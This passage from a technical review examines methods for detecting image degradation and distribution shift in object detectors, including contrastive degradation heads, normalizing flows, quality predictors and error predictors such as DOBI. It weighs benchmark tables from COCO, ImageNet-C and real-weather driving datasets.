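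There is also a version of the head trained without hard negatives. These are half-size crops of the degraded images, enlarged to the normal input size, which the full training pushes away from the uncropped versions. Arranged by how much of the method they include, the AUROCs are:

| Version | Severity 1 | Gain over the row above | Severity 5 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00 | – | 50.00 | – |
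| Raw multi-layer detector features | 63.58 | 13.58 | 80.41 | 30.41 |
| Binary classifier on those features | 85.39 | 21.81 | 90.19 | 9.78 |
| Contrastive head without hard negatives | 86.00 | 0.61 | 91.54 | 1.35 |
| Full head | 88.64 | 2.64 | 97.14 | 5.60 |

For mild damage, most of the gain comes from training on degraded examples, regardless of the objective. The raw features score lower than BRISQUE, and a plain classifier raises their score by almost 22 points. Strong damage is already detectable from the raw features. At severity 5, the head scores 47 points above chance, and the raw features account for about 30 of those points.

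The contrastive objective, including the hard negatives, adds 3.3 points at severity 1 and 7.0 at severity 5. At severity 5, the binary classifier scores a random degraded image below a random clean one in 9.8% of comparisons, and the full head does so in 2.9%. The contrastive objective therefore removes about 70% of the classifier's errors at severity 5, compared with about 22% at severity 1. The classifier's 85.4% at severity 1 also falls within the range of the four heads, whose results differ by nearly five points depending on the detector.

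Without the hard negatives, the contrastive head barely outperforms the classifier. Its advantage may therefore come more from the enlarged crops, which train the head to detect a loss of resolution, than from the contrastive objective. Training a classifier with the same enlarged crops as examples of degraded images would help settle this.

A plausible reason the contrastive head does better on strong damage is that it measures distance from a clean prototype. That distance increases whichever way an image moves in feature space, provided the embedding represents the change at all. A classifier instead learns which directions separate clean images from the faults in its training data. If snow moves an image in some other direction, the classifier's output may hardly change, however heavy the snow. Becker and colleagues also found that the contrastive head's embeddings form clusters by type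 of damage, which could help a system choose a remedy in a way that a single clean-or-degraded output can't.

The shares in the table depend on the order in which the parts are added. These controls all start from detector features, so they show what training adds to those features, but not how much worse the same training would work on features from a network never trained to detect objects.

### Whether the flows had a fair chance

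The flow baseline adapts a method designed for medical scans in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025). The method fits a flow with four coupling layers to features from all five stages of a network trained for the medical task. Hospitals can add such a monitor without altering a model that regulators have approved.

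It worked much better on brain scans, where the AUROC averaged 91.0% across ten kinds of artificial fault. It was 100% for noise, patient motion and several other faults, but fell to 78.2% for altered brightness curves and 61.6% for reduced resolution. The scans were also much more uniform than COCO images. Lotfi and colleagues removed the skull from each scan, aligned the brain to a standard atlas and rescaled the brightness before fitting the flow to 274 scans. COCO contains kitchens, beaches and football matches, and a flow fitted to all of these may also assign a high likelihood to a blurred kitchen. A flow on features might therefore suit a fixed camera over a production line better than the COCO result suggests.

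Becker and colleagues attribute the weak result mainly to compression. Fitting a density to full feature maps at realistic resolutions is impractical, so the flow receives only the average of each map over the whole image, and fine details that show damage may be lost. Flows on the last two stages did worst, with 61.5% at severity 5 for the single flow, which fits this explanation because later stages keep less fine detail. Viviers and colleagues similarly warn that encoding networks act as low-pass filters and may lose information about noise.

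However, averaging can't be the whole explanation. When Becker and colleagues replaced the head's attention-based pooling, which learns how much weight to give different features, with the same kind of plain average, its AUROC was still 85.5% at severity 1 and 96.3% at severity 5. Training may have adapted the features so that signs of damage remain after averaging, which a flow on frozen features cannot do. But that again suggests that training on degraded images is the important difference.

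The scoring put the flows at a further disadvantage. The monitor flags only low likelihoods, although Becker and colleagues mention evidence that shifted images can have high ones. They cite Viviers and colleagues for standardizing scores, but standardizing doesn't change the order of the images, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. They did not try that paper's normalized score distance, which flags deviations in both directions.

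The reported figures suggest that a two-sided score would have detected some of the degradation. At severity 2, the multi-scale flow on the first three stages had an AUROC of 50.2%, close to chance, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 21.8% of the degraded images, over four times as many as guessing would. Each of those images scored above at least 95% of the clean ones, which accounts for about 21 of the 50 points. The remaining 78% of degraded images must have scored above clean ones in at most 38% of comparisons. Many of them therefore scored as more normal than clean photographs, as blurred and faded images do under pixel flows.

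With a two-sided score, the CovariateFlow model of Viviers and colleagues reached 64.2% at severity 1 and 80.0% at severity 5 on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and 65.9% and 81.7% on CIFAR-10-C. Those flows worked on the pixels of small images, so the figures are only a rough guide to COCO. They suggest that the repair could lift a flow from chance to near the raw detector features or BRISQUE, but probably not to the head's level. It would add little computation for a flow on averaged features, since the gradient has to pass back only through the flow, not the whole image network.

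### Quality predictors without retraining

Becker and colleagues describe the quality predictors as repurposed models and did not retrain or calibrate them for COCO. The comparison is a fair test of how the predictors perform as downloaded, but a less fair test of whether quality-based features are worse than detector features, because only the degradation head was trained on COCO photographs.

The prototype distance partly removes this disadvantage by giving each predictor a set of clean COCO images for reference. For ARNIQA, it raised the AUROC at severity 1 to 73.6%, from 52.1% with the predicted score.

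With little work, an engineer could refit the linear regression that Agnolucci and colleagues use for ARNIQA's score so that it separates clean from degraded COCO images instead of predicting human ratings. The result could be compared directly with the 85.4% and 90.2% of the classifier on detector features, since both would have learned from degraded COCO photographs. If ARNIQA's embedding did as well, the head's advantage over quality predictors would come mostly from adaptation to COCO. Becker and colleagues did not include such a test.

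### Training on related faults

The head also had an advantage because it was trained on distortions from ARNIQA's list of 24, and most of the test corruptions closely resemble these. Viviers and colleagues raise the same objection to some contrastive methods, which build prior knowledge of the faults into the model, unlike their own flow.

In reply, Becker and colleagues stress that the test corruptions only partly match the training ones, and they report results for each corruption separately. The head easily detects several corruptions with no direct counterpart in training. At severity 1, its AUROC was 98.7% for artificial fog and almost 100% for blur through frosted glass. Fog reduces contrast and detail, and the head had been trained on other corruptions with these effects. Its AUROC was lower for frost (87.5%) and snow (82.9%), and close to chance (55.0%) for spatter, which imitates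 drops or mud on the lens. By severity 5, it was at least 94.8% for all three.

The head scored only 54.7% on the mildest brightness corruption, even though brightening was among its training distortions, so it doesn't simply recognize faults from its training. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the general-purpose methods and the flows weren't trained on any degraded images. A new kind of sensor fault could also be unlike anything in the head's training, and the COCO test contains few examples of such faults.

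The overlap can't explain the lead over ARNIQA, which is 15 points at severity 1, because ARNIQA learned from the same distortions with a very similar objective and also used half-size images as hard negatives.

### The missing control

Any of several differences between ARNIQA and the head could explain the 15-point gap. Agnolucci and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a general image network, while the head starts from a network trained to detect objects. The head was also trained on COCO photographs and uses attention to combine several layers. It takes in the whole image at 640 pixels, whereas ARNIQA was trained on much smaller crops.

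Becker and colleagues attribute the head's performance to features that are aligned with the detection task and arranged by type of damage. Their controls provide good evidence that degradation training helps and some evidence that the contrastive arrangement does, but they don't test whether features aligned with detection help. The head works on four detectors, so it doesn't depend on one design, but all four were trained to detect objects on COCO.

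Detection training may even make degradation harder to recognize, because detectors learn to ignore nuisances such as slight blur that don't change what an object is. Becker and colleagues describe this conflict. When they trained a detector's backbone only to recognize degradation, its detection accuracy collapsed, and training for both goals at once still reduced accuracy somewhat. A network that had never learned to ignore damage might be an equally good starting point, or a better one.

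Running the same method on a different backbone would show whether detection training explains the result. The backbone could be a network of similar size trained to classify images, or one with random starting weights. It would need the same training on COCO photographs, with the same distortions, enlarged crops and contrastive objective, as well as features from the same number of layers and a clean prototype computed in the same way. If it matched 88.6% and 97.1%, detection training would have contributed little, but a fall towards ARNIQA's 73.6% and 85.7% would make the case for detector features much stronger.

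A published model comes fairly close to this control. *Image Quality Assessment using Contrastive Learning* (2021) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a contrastive objective, so the network had never learned detection. Half of each training batch was artificially distorted photographs. The other half was ordinary pictures from COCO and other collections, which the method treats as containing realistic damage. The match is imperfect because the COCO benchmark counts those same kinds of pictures as clean. Becker and colleagues did not include this model in their comparison.

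Even if another backbone worked just as well, the detector's features would have the advantage of already being computed. The head adds 0.67 milliseconds to YOLOv10-m's 4.87 milliseconds per image, while a separate backbone would require running a second network on every frame.

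## Whether a monitor's score predicts the detector's errors

The COCO comparison counts a monitor as right whenever it flags a degraded photograph, even if the detector still finds every object in it. An operator may care more about the objects the detector misses, and a monitor that identifies degraded photographs perfectly can still predict those misses poorly.

Suppose a car's camera records 500 clear frames and 500 foggy ones, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 100 of the clear frames and 250 of the foggy ones. A monitor that flags exactly the foggy frames has an AUROC of 100% for detecting degradation. It flags 71% of the frames with a missed pedestrian but also 38% of the frames without one, so its AUROC for predicting misses is only about 66%.

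### Any shift, or only harmful shift

It is disputed whether the alarms on the other 250 foggy frames are mistakes. Becker and colleagues would defend them. Because nobody can collect labelled examples of every failure in advance, they train their monitor without any and measure how far an image departs from normal imaging. They treat the monitor as a check that can prompt the system to retake a picture or switch models. They accept that the detector can handle some degraded images easily and can fail on clean ones because of their content.

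The opposing view is that a monitor should raise an alarm only for harmful shift. If a detector works well in light rain, a monitor that stops the car in every shower makes the detector useless in rain. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, define harmful covariate shift as a change in the inputs after which a model can no longer be assumed to generalize. They point out that engineers often deliberately build in tolerance to some changes, for instance by training on altered copies of the images. Such a model works on a wider range of inputs than its training set contains, and a monitor that measures distance from the training set does not account for this.

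The Detectron tests whether a shift in the images harms a classifier, without needing labels for the new images. Given a batch of new images, it trains further classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but contradict it on the new batch. If the training data determines the correct labels for the new images, these classifiers can't contradict the original's correct answers without also getting training images wrong. If they contradict the original more often than classifiers trained the same way do on unseen normal images, the training data poorly supports the original's answers on the new batch.

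The method prioritizes agreement on the training data. With ten new images, it gives each contradiction of the original model a weight of 1/11, so contradicting it on all ten counts for 10/11, less than classifying one more training image correctly. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the test outperforms earlier methods particularly when only about ten images are available.

The Detectron trains new networks for every batch, which makes it too slow to check each frame in a car, and it was designed for classifiers. It also measures harm only indirectly, because when two classifiers label the same image differently, at least one is wrong, but it may be the one trained to disagree.

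The dispute would matter little in practice if degradation scores also predicted errors well. Several groups have measured how well they do.

### Human-oriented scores and a classifier's errors

Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, ask whether conventional image-quality scores predict a classifier's errors. In their causal diagram, an image determines both its quality score and the classifier's output, which is correct if it matches the true label. For any fixed image, the score adds no information about whether the output is correct, and changing the score would not affect its correctness. They conclude that a conventional quality score should not predict performance unless it depends on some of the same image features as the classifier.

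The formal argument proves less than it seems to because it holds the image X fixed, while a monitor compares different images. Across images, Q and M can be closely related because both depend on X, so Q can help predict M without causing it. Shared features wouldn't change the formal result if they are computed from the image alone, because fixing the image fixes them too. Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that their diagram allows a relationship between Q and M without guaranteeing one. It is still reasonable to claim that a score can predict errors only if it varies with something that affects the classifier. Whether existing scores do so has to be tested experimentally.

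They used all 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 ImageNet-C photographs. For every image, they computed four quality measures: CLIP-IQA, ARNIQA's predicted score, BRISQUE and total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. They also recorded whether each of three classifiers labelled the image correctly. They then fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the photographs to convert a score into a probability that the classifier is right, and tested it on the rest.

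The table gives the resulting AUROCs in per cent. Here AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified image gets a higher predicted probability than a misclassified one.

| Measure | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet34 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 47.7 | 50.0 | 48.5 |
| ARNIQA, predicted score | 51.7 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| BRISQUE | 56.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| CLIP-IQA | 56.7 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| Best match to a class name | 67.5 | 69.2 | 67.2 |

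The first four measures performed at or slightly above chance. Differences in subject matter between photographs can't fully explain this, because the rank correlation between average quality and average accuracy across the 75 corrupted versions of the dataset was also low, between 0.01 and 0.43. Fitting a separate regression for each of the 1,000 classes didn't help much, giving an average AUROC of 56.5%.

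The test is limited as evidence about monitors for two reasons. All of the images were corrupted, so it didn't measure how well a score separates corrupted images from clean ones. ARNIQA's predicted score is also close to chance at detecting mild degradation on COCO, while the distance between its embedding and a clean prototype does much better. Drenkow and Unberath didn't test that distance, so their result is evidence against the score but not necessarily against the embedding.

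When Drenkow and Unberath replaced the quality measure with the highest class probability from a trained ImageNet classifier, AUROC for predicting errors rose to between 81% and 85%. To keep the test fair, they took the score from one classifier and the errors from another. Corrupted images therefore contain information that predicts classifiers' errors, but the four quality measures capture little of it.

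A trained classifier isn't always available for a new task, so they also propose a measure that needs only the names of the classes. CLIP compares the image with each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and the score is the highest similarity. A sharp photograph of a dog should match the word "dog" closely, while a badly blurred one may match nothing well. This is the last row of the table, about ten points above CLIP-IQA. (Two variants based on the same similarities had AUROCs between 35% and 67%. The values far below 50% suggest that the regression sometimes fitted a slope with the wrong sign, since reversing a score of 35% would give 65%.)

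The class-name measure again performed best in a more realistic test, in which 1% to 20% of the photographs had mild to moderate corruption and the rest were clean. Its average AUROC was 64%, compared with 57% for CLIP-IQA, the next best.

For a car's monitor, though, the class-name measure has the same weakness as the detector's own confidence. A clear view of an empty road may match "pedestrian" and "cyclist" no better than a foggy crossing does. Drenkow and Unberath tested only classification, where every photograph contains an object to classify.

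### Quality scores trained on machines

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, also tested object detectors, and trained new quality predictors on the responses of machines instead of people. They applied ten kinds of artificial damage to 5,000 photographs from ImageNet and 5,000 from COCO, varying the strength separately for the main objects and the background, with five levels for each. The 25 combinations per kind of damage gave 250 versions of each photograph and 2.5 million images in all.

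Wang and colleagues ran 75 models on these images: 40 classifiers, 20 object detectors and 15 models that outline each object. They gave every degraded image two kinds of label. Consistency measures how closely a model's output matches its output on the undamaged photograph, and accuracy measures how closely it matches the human annotations. A detector that misses the same pedestrian with and without fog is consistent but inaccurate. For each task, they averaged each label over the models, giving better models more weight, and also combined the two labels into a composite.

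The table shows rank correlations between predicted quality and the detection labels, for photographs that the machine-trained predictors had not seen.

| Predictor | Trained to match | Consistency | Accuracy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | – | 0.371 | 0.223 | 0.318 |
| HyperIQA | People | 0.501 | 0.365 | 0.446 |
| MANIQA | People | 0.499 | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| DISTS | People | 0.617 | 0.409 | 0.527 |
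| ResNet-50 | Machines | 0.825 | 0.696 | 0.774 |
| ViT-small | Machines | 0.846 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
| RA-MIQA | Machines | 0.853 | 0.745 | 0.813 |

PSNR, which measures pixel error, and DISTS both compare the degraded image with the original, which a car doesn't have. Of the human-oriented predictors that need only the degraded image, MANIQA did best, with a composite correlation of 0.457. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the machine labels reached 0.774. RA-MIQA, the new model, adds a second network's summary of the image's regions to a vision transformer. On detection, it does only slightly better than the plain transformer, ViT-small, so most of the gain comes from the training data.

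It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the labels themselves, because the machine-trained predictors were trained on the same ten kinds of damage in other photographs, while MANIQA and HyperIQA were trained on a different collection of rated pictures. Training the same ResNet-50 on human ratings of these degraded images could separate the two effects. The advantage might also shrink for kinds of damage outside the ten.

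If harm depended heavily on the individual detector, each detector would need its own monitor. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the models at random and compared labels computed from 80% of them with labels from the other 20%. For detection, the average rank correlation was 0.94 for consistency and 0.96 for accuracy. Detectors therefore largely agree on which images are hard, so a single error-oriented monitor could plausibly serve several of them. But labels averaged over four detectors may hide one that reacts unusually.

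Agreement between classification and detection was much weaker. RA-MIQA trained on classification labels had a correlation of only 0.54 with the composite detection labels. When trained on detection labels, it reached 0.81 for outlining objects but only 0.46 for classification. Results about classifiers, such as those of Drenkow and Unberath, may therefore be a poor guide to detectors.

The location of the damage also matters. In one detection example, Wang and colleagues damaged the objects heavily and the background lightly. SSIM, a standard measure of similarity to the original image, was high at 0.81, but the models' performance score was only 0.046. Background damage was harder to assess. RA-MIQA's correlation was 0.86 for uniform damage, 0.83 for damage mainly to the objects and 0.72 for damage mainly to the background. Wang and colleagues suggest that background damage harms detectors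 indirectly, by removing context.

Of the ten kinds of damage, fog made detection performance hardest to predict. RA-MIQA's correlation was 0.66 for fog, compared with 0.89 for pixelation. Predictions were also less reliable for slight damage, to which the models respond less consistently. Both problems affect a car entering fog, when the damage is still slight.

### What 120 conditions say about one frame

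Becker and colleagues checked whether the conditions their degradation head detects most easily are also the ones that hurt the detector most. They applied ARNIQA's 24 distortions to COCO at five strengths, which makes 120 conditions. For each one, they computed the head's AUROC against clean photographs and the relative fall in YOLOv10-m's accuracy:

fall = 100 · (mAP_clean − mAP_degraded) / mAP_clean

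If mAP falls from 50 to 40, for example, the relative fall is 20%.

The Spearman correlation between the head's AUROC and the fall in mAP was 0.846, so conditions that the head separates better from clean images generally cause larger falls. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was only 0.405. Becker and colleagues attribute the lower value to AUROC levelling off near 100% while the fall in mAP can keep growing. By their figures, the head's AUROC is above 95% in 80 of the 120 conditions. Among those 80, AUROC varies too little to show whether the detector loses a little accuracy or most of it.

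This is good evidence that the head responds to image properties that affect detection. It is much weaker evidence about single frames, because each of the 120 points summarizes thousands of photographs, and AUROC can't be computed for a single frame. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in light blur and 60% in heavy blur, and the head gives every heavily blurred frame a higher score. The scores then rank the two conditions correctly. But among the heavily blurred frames, the detector may find a large pedestrian nearby in one and miss a small, distant one in another, while the head gives both frames the same score. Testing whether the score predicts errors on single frames would require comparing each image's score with the objects the detector missed in that image, ideally within one condition at a time.

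The correlation may also be lower for unfamiliar faults, because the head was trained on the same ARNIQA distortions used in the test.

The strength of a distortion also does not indicate how much harm it does. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, found that corruptions with the same name and severity level can differ in strength when they come from different sets. Gaussian blur appears in both ARNIQA's list and the extended ImageNet-C set, but at the mildest level the head's AUROC is 48% for ARNIQA's version and almost 100% for the other. Levels can also be out of order within one set. For ImageNet-C's colour saturation corruption, level 3 is milder than level 2 by all three measures they used. They present these measures as descriptions of distortion, not as estimates of how difficult an image is for a detector.

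### Predicting precision and recall from one image

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) take a more direct approach and predict the detector's performance itself. Their method, DOBI, uses one unlabelled image to estimate the detector's recall, precision and number of false detections per image at every confidence threshold, under the conditions in which the camera took the image.

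DOBI addresses the shortage of labelled failures by creating them. Blurring a labelled photograph leaves its labels valid, so engineers can run the detector on the blurred version and count its mistakes. Becker and colleagues used 18 conditions: clean images and 17 kinds of degradation, each at severity levels 3 to 5. They ran a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on each condition to detect only people, and recorded how recall and precision changed with the threshold.

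They then trained a small network to predict these curves from the detector's internal features. Every image in a condition had the same target, the curves for the whole condition. If the features leave the condition uncertain, the best prediction is roughly an average of the possible curves, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose recall at some threshold is 0.6 on clean images and 0.4 in heavy blur. If an image has a 70% chance of being heavily blurred and a 30% chance of being clean, the prediction should be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46.

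On new photographs, the predicted precision–recall curves differed from the true ones by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 when always predicting the average curve. However, the predictions were worse than the average curve for 4 of the 18 conditions.

Becker and colleagues also used the predicted curves to choose a confidence threshold for each image. They measured the result by F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The table shows F1 averaged over the 18 conditions.

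| How the threshold is chosen | F1 | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean images, then fixed | 0.6407 | 0.148 |
| Best for the average curve, then fixed | 0.6536 | 0.285 |
| DOBI, from each image | 0.6604 | 0.327 |
| Best on validation images of the true condition | 0.6604 | 0.344 |
| Best on test images of the true condition (oracle) | 0.6620 | 0.324 |

Using a single image, DOBI recovers about 93% of the gap between the clean-image threshold and the oracle, and it does as well as a method that is told the true condition. However, using one lower threshold everywhere, without any monitor, achieves about two-thirds of DOBI's gain over the clean-image threshold, so the monitor contributes the remaining 0.0068. When Becker and colleagues pooled all detections instead of averaging over conditions, DOBI's lead over the fixed lower threshold was only 0.0005, which could be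 due to chance. Kees and colleagues did not make this comparison for their adaptive threshold.

The improvement comes from finding more people, although false detections also increase. Pooled recall rose from 0.512 with the clean-image threshold to 0.566, while precision fell from 0.888 to 0.799. F1 rose most for frosted-glass blur, pixelation and Gaussian noise, and fell by 0.0039 in fog.

An engineer may prefer to limit false detections and find as many people as possible within that limit. The predicted curves can also be used to set thresholds for this, but they need adjusting first. With a limit of 0.1 false detections per image, thresholds taken straight from the predictions exceeded the limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions on average. After Becker and colleagues adjusted the method on labelled validation images, it stayed within the limit in every condition and reached a recall of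 0.462, against 0.438 for a cautious fixed threshold. They warn that this result isn't guaranteed under unseen conditions.

DOBI still doesn't predict which individual frames the detector will get wrong. Using one threshold per condition gave an F1 of 0.6607, as good as choosing a threshold for each image, so the method is in effect recognizing the condition. This is because two foggy photographs have the same target curves in training, even if one shows a large pedestrian and the other a tiny one. DOBI's advantage over a degradation score is that it predicts the detector's performance, so an engineer could set an alarm to sound when predicted recall at the working threshold falls below 0.4, whatever the image looks like.

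DOBI mostly recognizes conditions, so a simpler design also works well on the 18 conditions. Becker and colleagues trained a classifier to name the condition, then looked up the stored curve for it. The classifier was right for only 76% of images, but it tended to confuse conditions with similar curves, so its mistakes had little effect, and the resulting curves were more accurate than DOBI's. On 650 new combinations of two degradations, a version of DOBI with finer curves was more accurate than a lookup that blends stored curves in only 46% of cases, but its average error was lower, mainly because it made fewer large mistakes.

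DOBI weakens the argument that monitors must work without failure labels, because artificially corrupting images can produce as many labels as needed. However, these labels cover only the faults that someone chose to simulate. Becker and colleagues report that their predictions are least reliable outside the conditions they sampled, and can be worse there than the average curve. Versions they trained on natural differences in scene and time of day in BDD100K, an American driving dataset, also beat the average curve but improved the choice of threshold only slightly.

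### Predicting accuracy over a few frames

*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) describes an earlier monitor, trained on real driving video, that predicts a detector's mAP over a sliding window of ten frames. Rahman and colleagues chose a window because a trivial change in viewpoint can make accuracy jump between consecutive frames, and an alarm at every jump would be a nuisance.

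The monitor takes feature maps from several layers of the detector. It averages each map over its channels but keeps the positions, which preserves some information about where in the frame something changed. It then stacks the maps from a window of ten frames, and a second network assigns the window to one of five mAP bands, each 0.2 wide. The system treats an mAP below 0.4 as critical.

Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one driving dataset, trained the monitor on labelled video from a second and tested both on a third. The monitor therefore learned from the detector's mistakes on data from outside its training dataset, which are probably closer to those it would make in use. When the detector was Faster R-CNN, the monitor's predictions were off by 0.18 to 0.35 of a band on average, depending on the datasets. A simpler monitor that used only the last layer's features was off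 by 0.32 to 0.38, and one that used the confidence, size and overlap of the predicted boxes was off by 0.41 to 0.57. The box-based monitor's poor result is consistent with the problem of silent failure.

The monitor's errors are hard to judge without knowing how often each band occurred. If most windows fell into one band, a monitor that always predicted that band would also have a small average error. The approach also needs labelled video in which the detector performs poorly for the same reasons it will in deployment.

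Even a perfect predictor of mAP would not show whether a dirty lens or unfamiliar vehicles caused a drop in accuracy, so a system that must choose a remedy would still need some measure of the state of the image.

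## Real weather, unfamiliar scenes and false alarms

Most of the results so far come from clean photographs that researchers degraded with an algorithm. In those tests, the clean and degraded groups show the same scenes, and degraded images are at least as common as clean ones. For a car's camera, however, fog comes with different traffic, light and road surfaces, and most hours of driving contain no fog.

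### The degradation head in snow, rain and fog

Becker and colleagues tested their degradation head on three driving datasets with weather labels: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. They measured how well its score separates images taken in clear weather from images taken in bad weather. They did this for a head trained on the usual distortions and for one whose training included the artificial weather corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

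| Dataset | Weather | Without weather training | With weather training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.85 | 71.94 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.37 | 81.50 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.84 | 86.66 |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 64.96 | 88.52 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.32 | 95.31 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.20 | 81.33 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.04 | 97.30 |
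| DSERT-RoLL | Light snow | 51.32 | 81.02 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Light rain | 60.32 | 77.62 |

Without weather training, the head's average AUROC was about 76% over the seven heavy conditions, compared with 97% for the strongest artificial corruptions on COCO. Heavy rain was the hardest to detect, averaging about 69%. Real snow and fog were also much harder to detect than their artificial versions. AUROC was 99.3% for the strongest artificial snow, but only 68.9% and 85.3% for real heavy snow on the two datasets. Even the mildest artificial fog (98.7%) was easier to detect than real dense fog.

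One likely reason is that real fog hides distant objects and leaves nearby ones fairly sharp, while artificial fog is added to a flat photograph with no record of distance. Another is that the clear and snowy images show different places at different times, so scores within each group vary for reasons unrelated to snow. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that weather is confounded with scene content and recording conditions. This confounding could also raise a score, for example if most of the rainy images came from darker streets.

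Weather training raised the average for heavy conditions to 86%. It is easy to do because it needs no photographs of real bad weather. It turned a poor rain detector into a fairly good one on BDD100K, but added only three points on the snow images of Seeing Through Fog. It also requires designers to anticipate the weather, which weakens the claim that the head detects faults it was not trained on.

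In Becker and colleagues' results, weather training added 30 points in light snow and 10 in heavy snow, and about 17 points in both light and heavy rain. The version without weather training was no better than guessing in light snow. These results contradict the paper's statement that weather training helps less in light weather than in heavy weather.

They left light weather out of their main results because the boundary with normal conditions is unclear. For similar reasons they sorted some other images by hand, keeping BDD100K images labelled "rainy" only if they showed strong visible effects, such as rain streaks, reduced visibility or water on the windshield. They removed scenes with just a wet road, and did the same for rain in Seeing Through Fog. This makes sense for testing whether the head responds to heavy weather at all, and a detector may work well on a wet road. But a deployed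 monitor has to score the ambiguous frames too, and its AUROC on all rainy frames would probably be lower.

Becker and colleagues ran only the degradation head on these weather images, not a flow, image-quality predictor or confidence score, so the ranking of the monitors they found on COCO is untested in real weather.

### The same head on other cameras

They also applied the head to five other datasets, again with artificial corruptions, covering views from cars (KITTI and the visible-light images of FLIR), drones (VisDrone and UAVDT) and traffic cameras (DETRAC). The AUROC ranged from 82.8% to 94.7% at severity 1 and from 96.7% to 99.8% at severity 5. On three of the five, the head did better than on COCO, whose photographs vary more in subject. This is good evidence that the head's response to damage carries over to new scenes.

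These tests are weaker evidence about false alarms, because each compared degraded and clean images from the same dataset. Suppose that clean COCO images score 0.1, clean drone images 0.3 and degraded drone images 0.5. The AUROC on the drone images would be 100%, but a threshold of 0.2 chosen on COCO would flag every clean drone image.

Becker and colleagues also pooled COCO with each of the other datasets. At severity 1, the AUROC was 83.5% with VisDrone, 82.5% with FLIR and 89.8% with UAVDT. They take these high values as a sign that the head responds to degradation and not to which dataset an image came from. However, the pooled AUROC is not very sensitive to score differences between datasets. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and one dataset's scores are shifted up by one standard deviation, pooling lowers the AUROC by only about three points. With the same shift,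 a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on the lower-scoring dataset would give 26% on the higher-scoring one.

The observed losses were 2.6 points for VisDrone, 3.3 for FLIR and 0.6 for UAVDT, relative to the average of the two separate results. An offset of about that size is possible for VisDrone and FLIR, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the loss. Counting the alarms on clean images from each dataset, with the threshold set on COCO, would test this directly, but Becker and colleagues don't report that count.

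### Density models on foundation-model features

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on real weather. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images for reuse in many tasks. Keser and colleagues use one unchanged and fit a density model to its features for the Cityscapes training images. These features don't come from the detector, so the monitor doesn't need access to the detector.

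They tried four foundation models and five ways of describing the normal features, from similarity to the average feature vector, which resembles the distance from a clean prototype, to a normalizing flow. The table shows the percentage of images that the flow missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, for three of the foundation models. (Keser and colleagues label this figure FPR95 because they treat normal images as the positive class.)

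| Test images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog, lighter | 36 | 67 | 83 |
| Artificial fog, denser | 0 | 21 | 54 |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0 | 4 | 35 |
| Artificial lens flare | 5 | 47 | 80 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| Real night | 2 | 23 | 31 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 58 |
| Real unfamiliar objects on the road | 16 | 37 | 46 |
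| Artificially inserted objects | 2 | 43 | 69 |

With features from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, the flow caught at least 92% of the images with real fog, snow or darkness. These results are much better than the COCO benchmark would suggest for a flow, but they are somewhat inflated because Keser and colleagues used the same tests to choose which version of each foundation model to show. Rain was again difficult. The flow caught every image with artificial drops on the lens but missed about a third of the real rain images, which show wet surroundings without drops.

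The real weather images come from the ACDC dataset rather than Cityscapes, so the monitor might have responded to the new camera instead of the weather. In an earlier version of their paper, Keser and colleagues say they controlled for this by adding clear-weather ACDC images to the training data and to the normal test images. The published version reports the same figures without mentioning this step.

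Flows on ordinary image features also did well here. A flow on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 93% for the denser artificial fog, compared with 86% for a flow on features from CLIP's ResNet-50. In Becker and colleagues' test on COCO, no flow exceeded 74%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cityscapes, the normal data here, contains only street scenes, so a foggy one stands out, much as a faulty scan did among the aligned brain images of Lotfi and colleagues. Keser and colleagues also didn't test blur, noise or compression. Their results therefore don't show that a flow would beat the degradation head, but they suggest that the COCO ranking may not hold for a car that always drives through similar streets.

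### Alarms on clear images of new places

Keser and colleagues want a single monitor for every kind of shift, and by that standard the last two rows of the table are successes. But they are a problem for choosing a remedy. The flow flags 84% of the images with unfamiliar objects on the road, although the conditions match those of Cityscapes, and its score doesn't show whether an object or fog caused the flag.

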